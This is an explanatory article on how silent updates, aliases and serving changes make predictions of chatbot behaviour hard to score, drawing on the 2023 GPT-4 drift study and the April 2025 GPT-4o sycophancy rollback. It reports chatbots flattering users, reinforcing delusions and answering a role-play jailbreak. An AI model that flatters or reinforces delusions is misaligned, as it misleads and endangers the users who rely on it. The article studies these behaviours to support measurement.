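# Model version drift and silent updates as obstacles to scoring predictions of AI behaviour

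## What a scorable prediction needs, and what a model name covers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, keep changing after release. The company that runs one may retrain it, rewrite the instructions that accompany each conversation or move it to different hardware, and the product usually keeps its name. Behaviour drift is a change over time in how the system under one name responds to the same inputs. A silent update is a change that the company does not tell users about at the time. Either can make a prediction about a model's behaviour hard to score, because the system eventually tested may not be the one the forecaster had in mind.

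Researchers first measured drift in ChatGPT in 2023. It drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users found the new version outrageously flattering, and the company rolled back to the earlier version after a week (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*). Drift also matters to regulators, who assess a model for compliance at the start and then assume that the provider will keep serving the same one (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

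### A claim, a probability and a test

An advance prediction of model behaviour consists of a claim, a probability that the claim is true, and a test to settle it, all recorded before anyone knows the result. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.9 to the claim "ChatGPT will praise a plainly bad business plan in fewer than 10% of trials".

A prediction has to come before the result because almost anyone can explain a result they already have. Kirgis and colleagues compared two runs of the same conversations, in which a simulated user slides into delusional ideas, under the same OpenAI model name. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour (flattery, feeding the delusion) as good. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. Someone who saw only the August figures could have persuasively explained them by saying that companies train chatbots to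 please, and the October figures could have been explained just as persuasively as companies responding to lawsuits. Both explanations would have been written to fit known results, so those results could not have proved them wrong.

Suppose a person who understands a model gets nine in ten predictions of a certain kind right, and a guesser gets five in ten. One correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the predictor understands the model by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and five in a row multiply them by almost 19. Explaining a known result barely changes the odds, because a guesser can do it nearly as often.

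Forecasters commonly score such predictions with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no claim, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim proves true and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. If the real chance of the claim is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters minimise the score they expect by stating the probability they actually believe.

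Suppose that one version of ChatGPT praises the bad plan in 3% of trials and another in 30%. The forecaster's 0.9 scores 0.01 if the tester uses the first version and 0.81 if the tester uses the second, although the forecaster's understanding is the same in both cases. Hedging does not solve this problem. A forecaster who knows exactly how both versions behave, but thinks the tester equally likely to use either, can do no better than forecast 0.5, which scores 0.25. Someone who knows nothing about either version can get the same score with the same forecast.

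### The layers behind a product name

A prediction's target is the exact system the prediction is about. The name "ChatGPT" does not identify a target, because it covers several layers that different people can change.

The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the lowest layer of what a model name covers. When a provider keeps a model on its own computers, only the provider can change the weights. Outsiders cannot inspect them and at best get an announcement of a change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 10 February 2026 promised answers "more measured and grounded in tone" from GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT. That change is directly relevant to how often the model praises a bad plan, but the notice includes no figure that a forecaster could use to work out the size of the effect.

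A provider can change the system prompt, the instructions it places before the user's text, without retraining the model. OpenAI had rewritten the prompt for the same model on 22 January to make the default personality more conversational, so the company adjusted the tone of one product twice in three weeks by two different means. Its notice gave the purpose of the new prompt but not the wording. Users can also choose a tone and a degree of warmth in ChatGPT's settings. Developers who reach a model through its application programming interface (API), the channel for requests from other software, normally supply their own instructions.

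Sampling settings control how the software picks each token (a word or part of one). The model gives every candidate token a score z, and the software converts these scores into probabilities with the formula P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If only two candidates matter and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is drawn 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5. Many APIs let the caller choose T, but OpenAI does not for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Only OpenAI controls that model's temperature, so callers cannot hold it constant.

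Reasoning settings, which control how long a model works on a problem before it answers, are easier to see but just as easy to get wrong. A tester who leaves the setting blank gets the default, which OpenAI set to medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium again for GPT-5.5. In ChatGPT, a setting can also change while its label stays the same. OpenAI mistakenly lowered the "Extended" thinking level of GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026 and restored it 25 days later, on 4 February.

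A model name also covers the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and return its answers. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said that the weights were unchanged. But changes at this level can matter a good deal. On 25 September the company fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. If someone had tested the business plan as a scanned page that week, the answer could have depended on the day of the test. Without the notice, an outsider would have seen that the models had become better at reading images but not why.

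Providers run routers, which choose the model that answers each message, and safety classifiers, which check messages for risky content. In October 2025 OpenAI was routing conversations with signs of acute distress to a model other than the one the user had selected. It said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, so a tester who does not ask may never know. Routing rules also change. Gizmodo reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to its reasoning model. Usage limits can also trigger a fallback, which is an answer from a different model than the one the user selected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a fallback on the $200 plan, where users who exhaust their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to a GPT-5.6 model, so the model can change during a long enough test.

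ChatGPT can draw on a person's past chats, and since June 2026 it has done so for free users too, though from a reduced set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). The model may therefore receive different inputs from two people who paste in the same business plan. Neowin reported that users can see some of the context behind a personalised answer, and can edit or delete outdated memories. In ChatGPT, the provider mostly decides whether to add or withdraw tools such as web search, while a developer using the API chooses among the tools on offer.

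How much the outer layers matter seems to depend on the behaviour being measured. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through an API name that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's behaviour, with 14 conversations in each. Bad behaviour, weighted by strength, averaged 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in ChatGPT, and the model referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT. The gap for sycophancy alone was 1.98 against 1.66, well within the margin of error. On that evidence, a forecaster interested in sycophancy might have been able to test either one, but a forecaster interested in referrals to help would have reached opposite conclusions from the two.

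### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, usually identified by a date. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without changing the name. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI pointed the name gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model, at a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. Customers who wanted the previous version had to ask for gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. A prediction made before the switch would have kept referring to the same model only if it used the dated name.

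ChatGPT's own model has been harder to tie to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the documentation for the alias chat-latest, warns that the company will regularly update the underlying snapshot, and it offers no dated version to go back to. OpenAI logged new snapshots under this alias on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. In June OpenAI described the alias as pointing to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and from August as pointing to the latest model for paying subscribers. Free users were moving to GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT's latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026). A test through chat-latest after that date is therefore weak evidence of what a free user would see.

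A date, or the lack of one, is not enough to show whether a model name refers to a fixed version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to put dates in its snapshot names and offer undated aliases beside them. In 2025 it typically pointed an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Anthropic has left dates out of its snapshot names since the Claude 4.6 generation. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, though the names look alike. OpenAI's documentation is less clear. Its *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let a customer lock in a version, but lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra.

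Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but reserves the right to change the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it, and acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them among the 19 services from OpenAI. Their statistical test could not distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. They asked two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius, what had happened, and both declined to give details.

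### Why a second test can disagree with the first

Suppose a test in March finds praise in 6% of trials and a repeat in June finds it in 14%. The model may have changed, but random sampling, a changed test or a changed grader could also explain the difference.

Random sampling alone can make a test give the wrong verdict. If a system's long-run rate of praise is 8%, the claim is true of it, but a test of 20 independent trials confirms the claim only if no more than one answer contains praise, which happens about 52% of the time. Two such tests of an unchanged system will contradict each other about half the time. With 200 trials, roughly 18% of tests still give the wrong verdict. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it because, as Chauvin and colleagues explain, a model's internal scores shift slightly depending on which other requests the computer is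 processing at the same moment, and successive requests may go to different processors.

A changed system is the most likely explanation for the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found between August and October 2025. GPT-4o's results were roughly equal in the same two runs, and a difference in test procedure should have affected them too. Procedure might have differed because Kirgis and colleagues took the August figures from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, instead of running that test themselves. OpenAI announced an update on 3 October to help GPT-5 Instant recognise users in distress. That update is a plausible cause of the reversal, but nobody has shown that it was.

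Changing the test can change the verdict even if the provider changes nothing. Kirgis and colleagues ran five conversations about conspiracy theories with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it showed more bad behaviour than good in all of them. The reverse was true in three of their five conversations about mania and psychosis. A second tester who chose different opening messages could easily have reported results that looked like a different model's.

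The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response shows the predicted behaviour, and graders agree poorly on flattery. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants mark every response. Their agreement on whether a response was sycophantic was 0.195 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on whether it referred the user to help, with a kappa of 0.73. The study's main comparisons came out the same whichever grader the researchers used, because the differences between the models were large. A prediction with a 10% threshold is much more sensitive to the choice of grader. If the grader is itself a model behind an alias, it can drift while the model being tested stays the same. Researchers can detect this by keeping the old responses and having the new grader mark them again.

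### What the business-plan claim leaves open

Anyone trying to score "ChatGPT will praise a plainly bad business plan in fewer than 10% of trials" would have to settle at least these points:

- Which ChatGPT? In November 2026 OpenAI was giving free users GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying users could get GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on their plan, the thinking level they chose and how far the rollout had reached.
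- Does a test through the API count, and if so under which model name and with what system prompt?
- When does the test take place, and what happens if OpenAI updates or withdraws the model before then, or halfway through?
- Is the account new, or does it have memories and a chosen personality? Can the model search the web?
- Which business plan, or how many different ones, and who says that they are plainly bad?
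- What does the user ask? "Is this any good?" and "List the flaws" invite different answers, and so does a user who mentions having quit a job to pursue the plan.
- Does one kind word in an otherwise damning reply count as praise? Who decides, and what if two graders disagree?
- How many trials are there, each in a fresh conversation or not, and do answers from a fallback model count?

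## 2023: the first measurements of drift in ChatGPT

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was getting worse. Some suspected OpenAI of degrading it to save computing costs, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same questions and found both large improvements and large declines. ChatLog, an earlier project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, had found mostly small shifts on common benchmarks. OpenAI has since retired all four versions, so the results don't show how current models behave.

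### What the study compared

OpenAI's API offered each version as a dated snapshot. For GPT-4 these were gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, and GPT-3.5 had a similar pair. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave customers two weeks' notice that the alias gpt-4 would move to the June snapshot on 27 June, so this was not a silent update. The notice called gpt-4 a "stable" model name, although the model behind it would change. In July OpenAI also called the dated snapshots "stable" and promised not to alter their outputs. It conceded that the new versions might be worse at some tasks but did not say which.

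Chen and colleagues sent their questions through the API with no system prompt of their own and a temperature of 0.1, which makes answers nearly repeatable. They were therefore testing the models behind ChatGPT, without whatever else OpenAI had built into the website. For each of eight tasks they chose one main measure, such as the share of correct answers. They also recorded the length of each reply and how often the two versions' final answers differed. Their clearest results were these:

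| Task | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Gave an opinion | 97.6% → 22.1% | Nearly all in both months |
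| Code, exactly as returned | 50 | Passed the tests | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Code, with extra text removed | 50 | Passed the tests | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |

The sensitive questions were ones that a chatbot is not supposed to answer, and the researchers labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When the researchers put the same questions inside a popular "jailbreak", a story that asks the chatbot to play an amoral character, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times. GPT-4 tended to explain its refusals at length in March, but in June it usually just apologised.

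GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A prediction about a particular question was riskier than one about the overall score, which would have come out much the same in either month.

Some of those differences could be random variation. Chen and colleagues checked for this on the opinion survey with a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model. They ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, far more than random variation would explain. They gave no such baseline for the medical exam, so an unknown part of the 12.2% may be random variation.

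### Prime numbers: a lost ability or a different guess

The prime-number result attracted the most attention. A typical question was "Is 17077 a prime number?", followed by an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 wrote out its steps in March, with replies averaging 638 characters, but in June it gave only the answer, and the average fell to 3.9 characters. In March GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion, so its official answer was wrong. The June version usually reasoned before answering.

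All 500 numbers in the first version of the study, from July 2023, were prime. GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A model that always answers yes would score at least as well on this test as one that recognises primes.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, made this objection and tested the models on composite numbers, which the original test lacked. They used 500 composites, each the product of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, while the June version classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only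 their default guess had changed. They also noted that in most of the March transcripts, GPT-4 listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

The objection relies on a distinction between capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour, what it does with the prompt it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which a company does not repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes how the model responds, and companies do it regularly. Behaviour should therefore change much more often than capability. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 had lost any mathematical ability in three months, but it does not show what happened, and OpenAI had not disclosed what it did to the model between the two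 snapshots.

The final version of Chen and colleagues' study, from October 2023, adds 500 composite numbers to the test, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and cites Narayanan and Kapoor's similar findings. The 84% and 51% come from this balanced test. GPT-4's 51% in June is about what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. It answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so it was right about nearly every composite and wrong about nearly every prime.

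The March score of 84% is well above chance, but may not reflect much more ability than guessing. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84% on average. Chen and colleagues also read eight of the March answers closely and judged the logic mostly sound. Seven reached the correct conclusion, for five primes, 16,450 and 9,175. The eighth was wrong about 4,323, which is divisible by 3. The last-digit rule gives the same eight answers.

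This does not prove that GPT-4 was using a shortcut. For 9,241, it wrote out a division by every prime from 7 to 89, and although six of the answers were slightly wrong, it is hard to call this pretending. But the test was too easy to show whether the March version could identify primes in general, so it could not show that the June version had lost that ability.

The happy-number questions are better evidence that GPT-4 had lost a useful behaviour. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each question required GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in a short range. In March it got 27% right when it was free to answer at once and 83.6% when told to work step by step, so writing out the steps clearly helped. In June the figures were 32% and 35.2%, and the replies to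 the step-by-step prompt averaged ten characters. The two versions were about equally accurate without steps, but the June version had stopped writing them out when told to.

Even this does not show whether GPT-4 had lost a capability. If a differently worded prompt had led the June version to write out its steps and reach the right totals, the capability would still have been there. Failures on several prompts would have made a loss more likely, although another prompt might still have worked. A forecaster who writes that a model "can" do something has to say how hard the tester should try to get the model to do it. A prediction that the model will do it when given a specific prompt is easier to score.

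Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the prime questions and confirmed that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step. They also pointed out that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, since people build their workflows around prompts that have worked.

### Code that was correct but would not run

For the coding test, Chen and colleagues used 50 recent problems from the easy category of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They asked for only the code and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which runs a program against a set of tests. The judge accepted 26 of GPT-4's 50 replies in March and 5 in June.

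Most of the June failures came from formatting. GPT-4 had begun putting triple quotation marks before and after its code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, and Python cannot run a file that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the study for counting this formatting against the newer model without checking whether the code itself was correct. In the final version, which includes that check, the judge accepted 26 of the March programs and 35 of the June ones once the extra text was removed. GPT-4 had therefore become better at solving the problems, although its unedited replies had become much less usable.

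The two results matter to different people. Someone who copies code out of a chat window would have been better off in June, but a company whose software passed GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter would have seen failures rise from about half of replies to nine in ten. The prompt had asked for code only, so it is fair to say the June replies failed to follow instructions. Some readers of the paper's first version wrongly called this a decline in coding ability.

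### Weaker instruction following as an explanation

Chen and colleagues thought that in many of GPT-4's changes, the June version was following users' instructions less faithfully. It skipped the steps it was told to write, added text to code when told not to, and declined to choose an option in the opinion survey, saying that an AI has no personal opinions.

Some tests used instructions that required almost no knowledge, to measure instruction-following separately from skill. GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June when told to avoid saying "sorry" or "as an AI model" in its responses to the sensitive questions. Its success rate on three simple formatting tasks, such as adding a comma after each word, changed by no more than four percentage points between March and June when each task was given alone, but fell by 24 points when it had to add the commas and remove quotation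 marks together.

The most dramatic result in this part of the study is also the weakest, because it depends on capitalization. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 was scored as complying 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but began its answers with a capital letter. A grader that ignored capitals would presumably have found hardly any change.

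GPT-4 improved, however, on another of the study's tasks, in which Chen and colleagues connected the models to a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In the example they examined, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in the format the program required, so the program returned an error. If that was typical, GPT-4 had become much better at following this format. GPT-3.5's instruction following showed no consistent trend.

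"Weaker instruction following" is therefore a fair summary of several results, but it does not explain them. The survey refusals could equally have occurred because OpenAI decided that its model should not express political opinions. Chen and colleagues suspected that a stronger safety layer caused the drop in answers to sensitive questions. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes after March, which would have changed the model's usual answer from yes to no. These explanations are guesses, and OpenAI declined to comment on the study. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

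The Harvard Data Science Review published the study in 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*). Its strongest findings are about behaviour. In June, GPT-4 wrote far fewer reasoning steps, expressed far fewer opinions, answered fewer sensitive questions and wrapped its code in extra marks. The evidence does not support the popular conclusion that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

### Two predictions scored on the 2023 data

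Suppose a forecaster in early 2023 gave a probability of 0.9 to the claim "GPT-4 will classify at least 70% of the numbers correctly as prime or composite". On the final version of the test, the claim is true of the March snapshot, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), but false of the June snapshot, which gives it a score of 0.81.

Naming the snapshot would settle which version counts, but the verdict also depends on which numbers the tester picks:

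| Numbers in the test | March accuracy | June accuracy | Score of the 0.9 forecast, March / June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.01 / 0.81 |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | 0.01 / 0.81 |
| 500 composites with no factor below 30 | Almost none correct | Almost all correct | 0.81 / 0.01 |

The same forecast fails in March and succeeds in June when tested on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. On an equal mixture of primes and those harder composites, both snapshots would have scored near 50%, and the forecast would have failed both times. The forecast has to specify the model and the numbers to be tested, or at least how the tester will draw them.

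A second forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim "GPT-4's code will work on at least half of the 50 problems". If "work" means that the judge accepts GPT-4's reply exactly as written, the forecast scores 0.01 in March, when 52% passed, and 0.81 in June, when 10% did. If it means that the program is correct once the surrounding text is removed, the forecast scores 0.01 both times, because 52% and 70% passed. Under either definition, 26 of the 50 programs passed in March, so two more failures would have made the claim false.

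With a threshold of 60%, the claim would be false of both snapshots if the code has to run as written. If the code only has to be correct, the claim would be false in March and true in June. The same replies can therefore make GPT-4 seem to have improved, declined or stayed the same, depending on the verb and the threshold in the prediction.

### Whether anyone can repeat the comparison

Chen and colleagues could make these comparisons, and Narayanan and Kapoor could test new numbers, because OpenAI kept the March snapshots available after it had moved the aliases. OpenAI had planned to withdraw the snapshots on 13 September 2023, but after hearing from customers, it decided to keep them available until at least June 2024.

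All four snapshots are now gone from the standard API. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down both GPT-3.5 snapshots on 13 September 2024 and gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026. It scheduled gpt-4-0613 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 that day. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed gpt-4-0613 among its upcoming shutdowns. The company says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, but ordinary researchers cannot count on that.

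Such records may be inaccurate. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a complaint that the company had scheduled another GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, for shutdown in October 2026 although it had already stopped working in March. Anyone who needs an old snapshot to settle a prediction would do well to check that it still responds to requests.

Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' replies, so other researchers can regrade the 2023 answers. They could, for instance, accept capital letters in the bracket test and see how much of the drop remains. But they can no longer test the June version of GPT-4 with a new prompt to see whether it could still count happy numbers when it wrote out the steps.

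## 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-5 updated under unchanged names

Researchers could compare two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 because OpenAI offered each under its own dated name. ChatGPT users could not choose between versions of GPT-4o in this way. Within a year of introducing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed.

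Users could easily describe how GPT-4o changed with the April 2025 update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two posts about the episode, says the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

### How training made GPT-4o more flattering

To update a model in ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

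OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. The update also changed how GPT-4o used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

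OpenAI has not published its ratings or weights, but invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a model can give a frank or a flattering answer to someone with a bad business plan. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing users would look harmless in separate tests but together make the model favour flattery.

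*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter post OpenAI published during the rollback, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Both explanations come from OpenAI, which called the more detailed one an early assessment.

### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the update

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it.

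The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. One of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would score well whether or not its answers were good. The test's other measures, such as which of two answers users preferred, had much the same weakness.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

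Even an OpenAI employee with all the test results would have had little reason to predict the flattery, and outsiders had much less information. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Its release note, dated 25 April, listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive. The update was therefore partly disclosed, but readers of the note would not have learned that the model had become more agreeable. OpenAI later admitted that its notes had contained too little information.

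### What users met between 24 and 29 April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. On Sunday its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly.

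OpenAI began rolling GPT-4o back to its previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paying users later that day. Kirgis and colleagues wrote that the rollback came after a week, but by OpenAI's dates it came four to five days after the release began.

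The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared user-extracted copies of the system prompts from before and after the Sunday change. The old prompt instructed GPT-4o to "try to match the user’s vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. An OpenAI employee had suggested that the original prompt caused the problem, but the company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction had not caused it and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Someone with only the two prompts as evidence could easily have identified the wrong cause.

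The following table applies this history to the claim "ChatGPT will praise a plainly bad business plan in fewer than 10% of trials". It uses hypothetical rates of 6% for the old weights, 40% for the new weights with the old prompt, and 15% for the new weights with the new prompt.

| When | What answered the user | Hypothetical rate of praise | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Old weights, old prompt | 6% | True |
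| Before 24 April, for users given the new version in the A/B test | New weights, old prompt | 40% | False |
| 24–25 April, during the release | Old or new weights, old prompt | 6% or 40% | Depends on the user |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | New weights, old prompt | 40% | False |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | New weights, new prompt | 15% | False |
| 28–29 April, during the rollback | New or old weights | 15% or 6% | Depends on the user |
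| After the rollback | Old weights, prompt not disclosed | 6%, if the prompt makes little difference | True |

On Tuesday afternoon, a forecast of 0.9 could have earned a Brier score of either 0.01 or 0.81, depending on whether the tester paid for ChatGPT.

A tester who pooled results from many accounts would get an average of the rates for the versions those accounts received. During the release, the pooled rate would be 6% plus 34 percentage points times the share of answers from the new weights, so the claim would become false once that share passed about 12%. During the rollback, the gap between the versions would be nine points, so the claim would become true again once the share of answers from the new weights fell below about 44%.

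Averaging over time has a similar effect. Suppose the tester ran the same number of trials each day from 21 April to 4 May, and each version gave half the answers on 24 April and on 29 April. The overall rate would be about 15%, so the claim would be false, even though it would have been true on eight of the 14 days.

The rollback may not have restored the system people had been using. OpenAI said that it had returned to the previous version of GPT-4o, but not whether it had kept the Sunday prompt. On 12 May it changed the model's instructions again to make image generation more reliable. OpenAI may also have rolled back to a version that Altman considered too flattering. His remark was about "the last couple of" updates, which may have included the one before April's, listed in OpenAI's release notes on 27 March.

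After the episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to announce updates even if they seemed subtle. Five weeks later, on 6 June, it said it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Its release notes have no entry for the deployment, so anyone relying on them would have learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it.

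### The same models in ChatGPT and through the API

OpenAI did not say in its two posts how much more flattering GPT-4o became in April. In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues measured flattery and several more worrying behaviours in GPT-4o and GPT-5. They tried 14 opening messages on each model, once in ChatGPT and once through the API, which produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Five of the openings suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and the other four covered subjects such as AI consciousness and half-formed scientific theories.

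Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in every conversation. It was instructed to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to introduce such thinking itself. For the ChatGPT tests, research assistants copied messages between the two by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next. For the API tests, software sent the messages to the aliases chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers.

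Two research assistants graded every answer for four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as praising the user or reinforcing a delusion. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. An answer that strongly reinforced a delusion and contained two mild compliments would score 5 for bad behaviour (3 + 1 + 1). The table gives the average score per turn, followed by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the test with similar conversations.

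| Behaviour | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviour | 7.40 ± 1.33 | 12.70 ± 1.48 | 2.26 ± 0.42 | 1.95 ± 0.65 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 ± 0.71 | 6.59 ± 0.84 | 1.06 ± 0.25 | 1.02 ± 0.40 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 1.98 ± 0.45 | 0.78 ± 0.17 | 0.77 ± 0.26 |
| All good behaviour | 2.39 ± 0.72 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 3.22 ± 0.66 | 5.05 ± 0.80 |
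| Pushing back | 0.31 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.18 |
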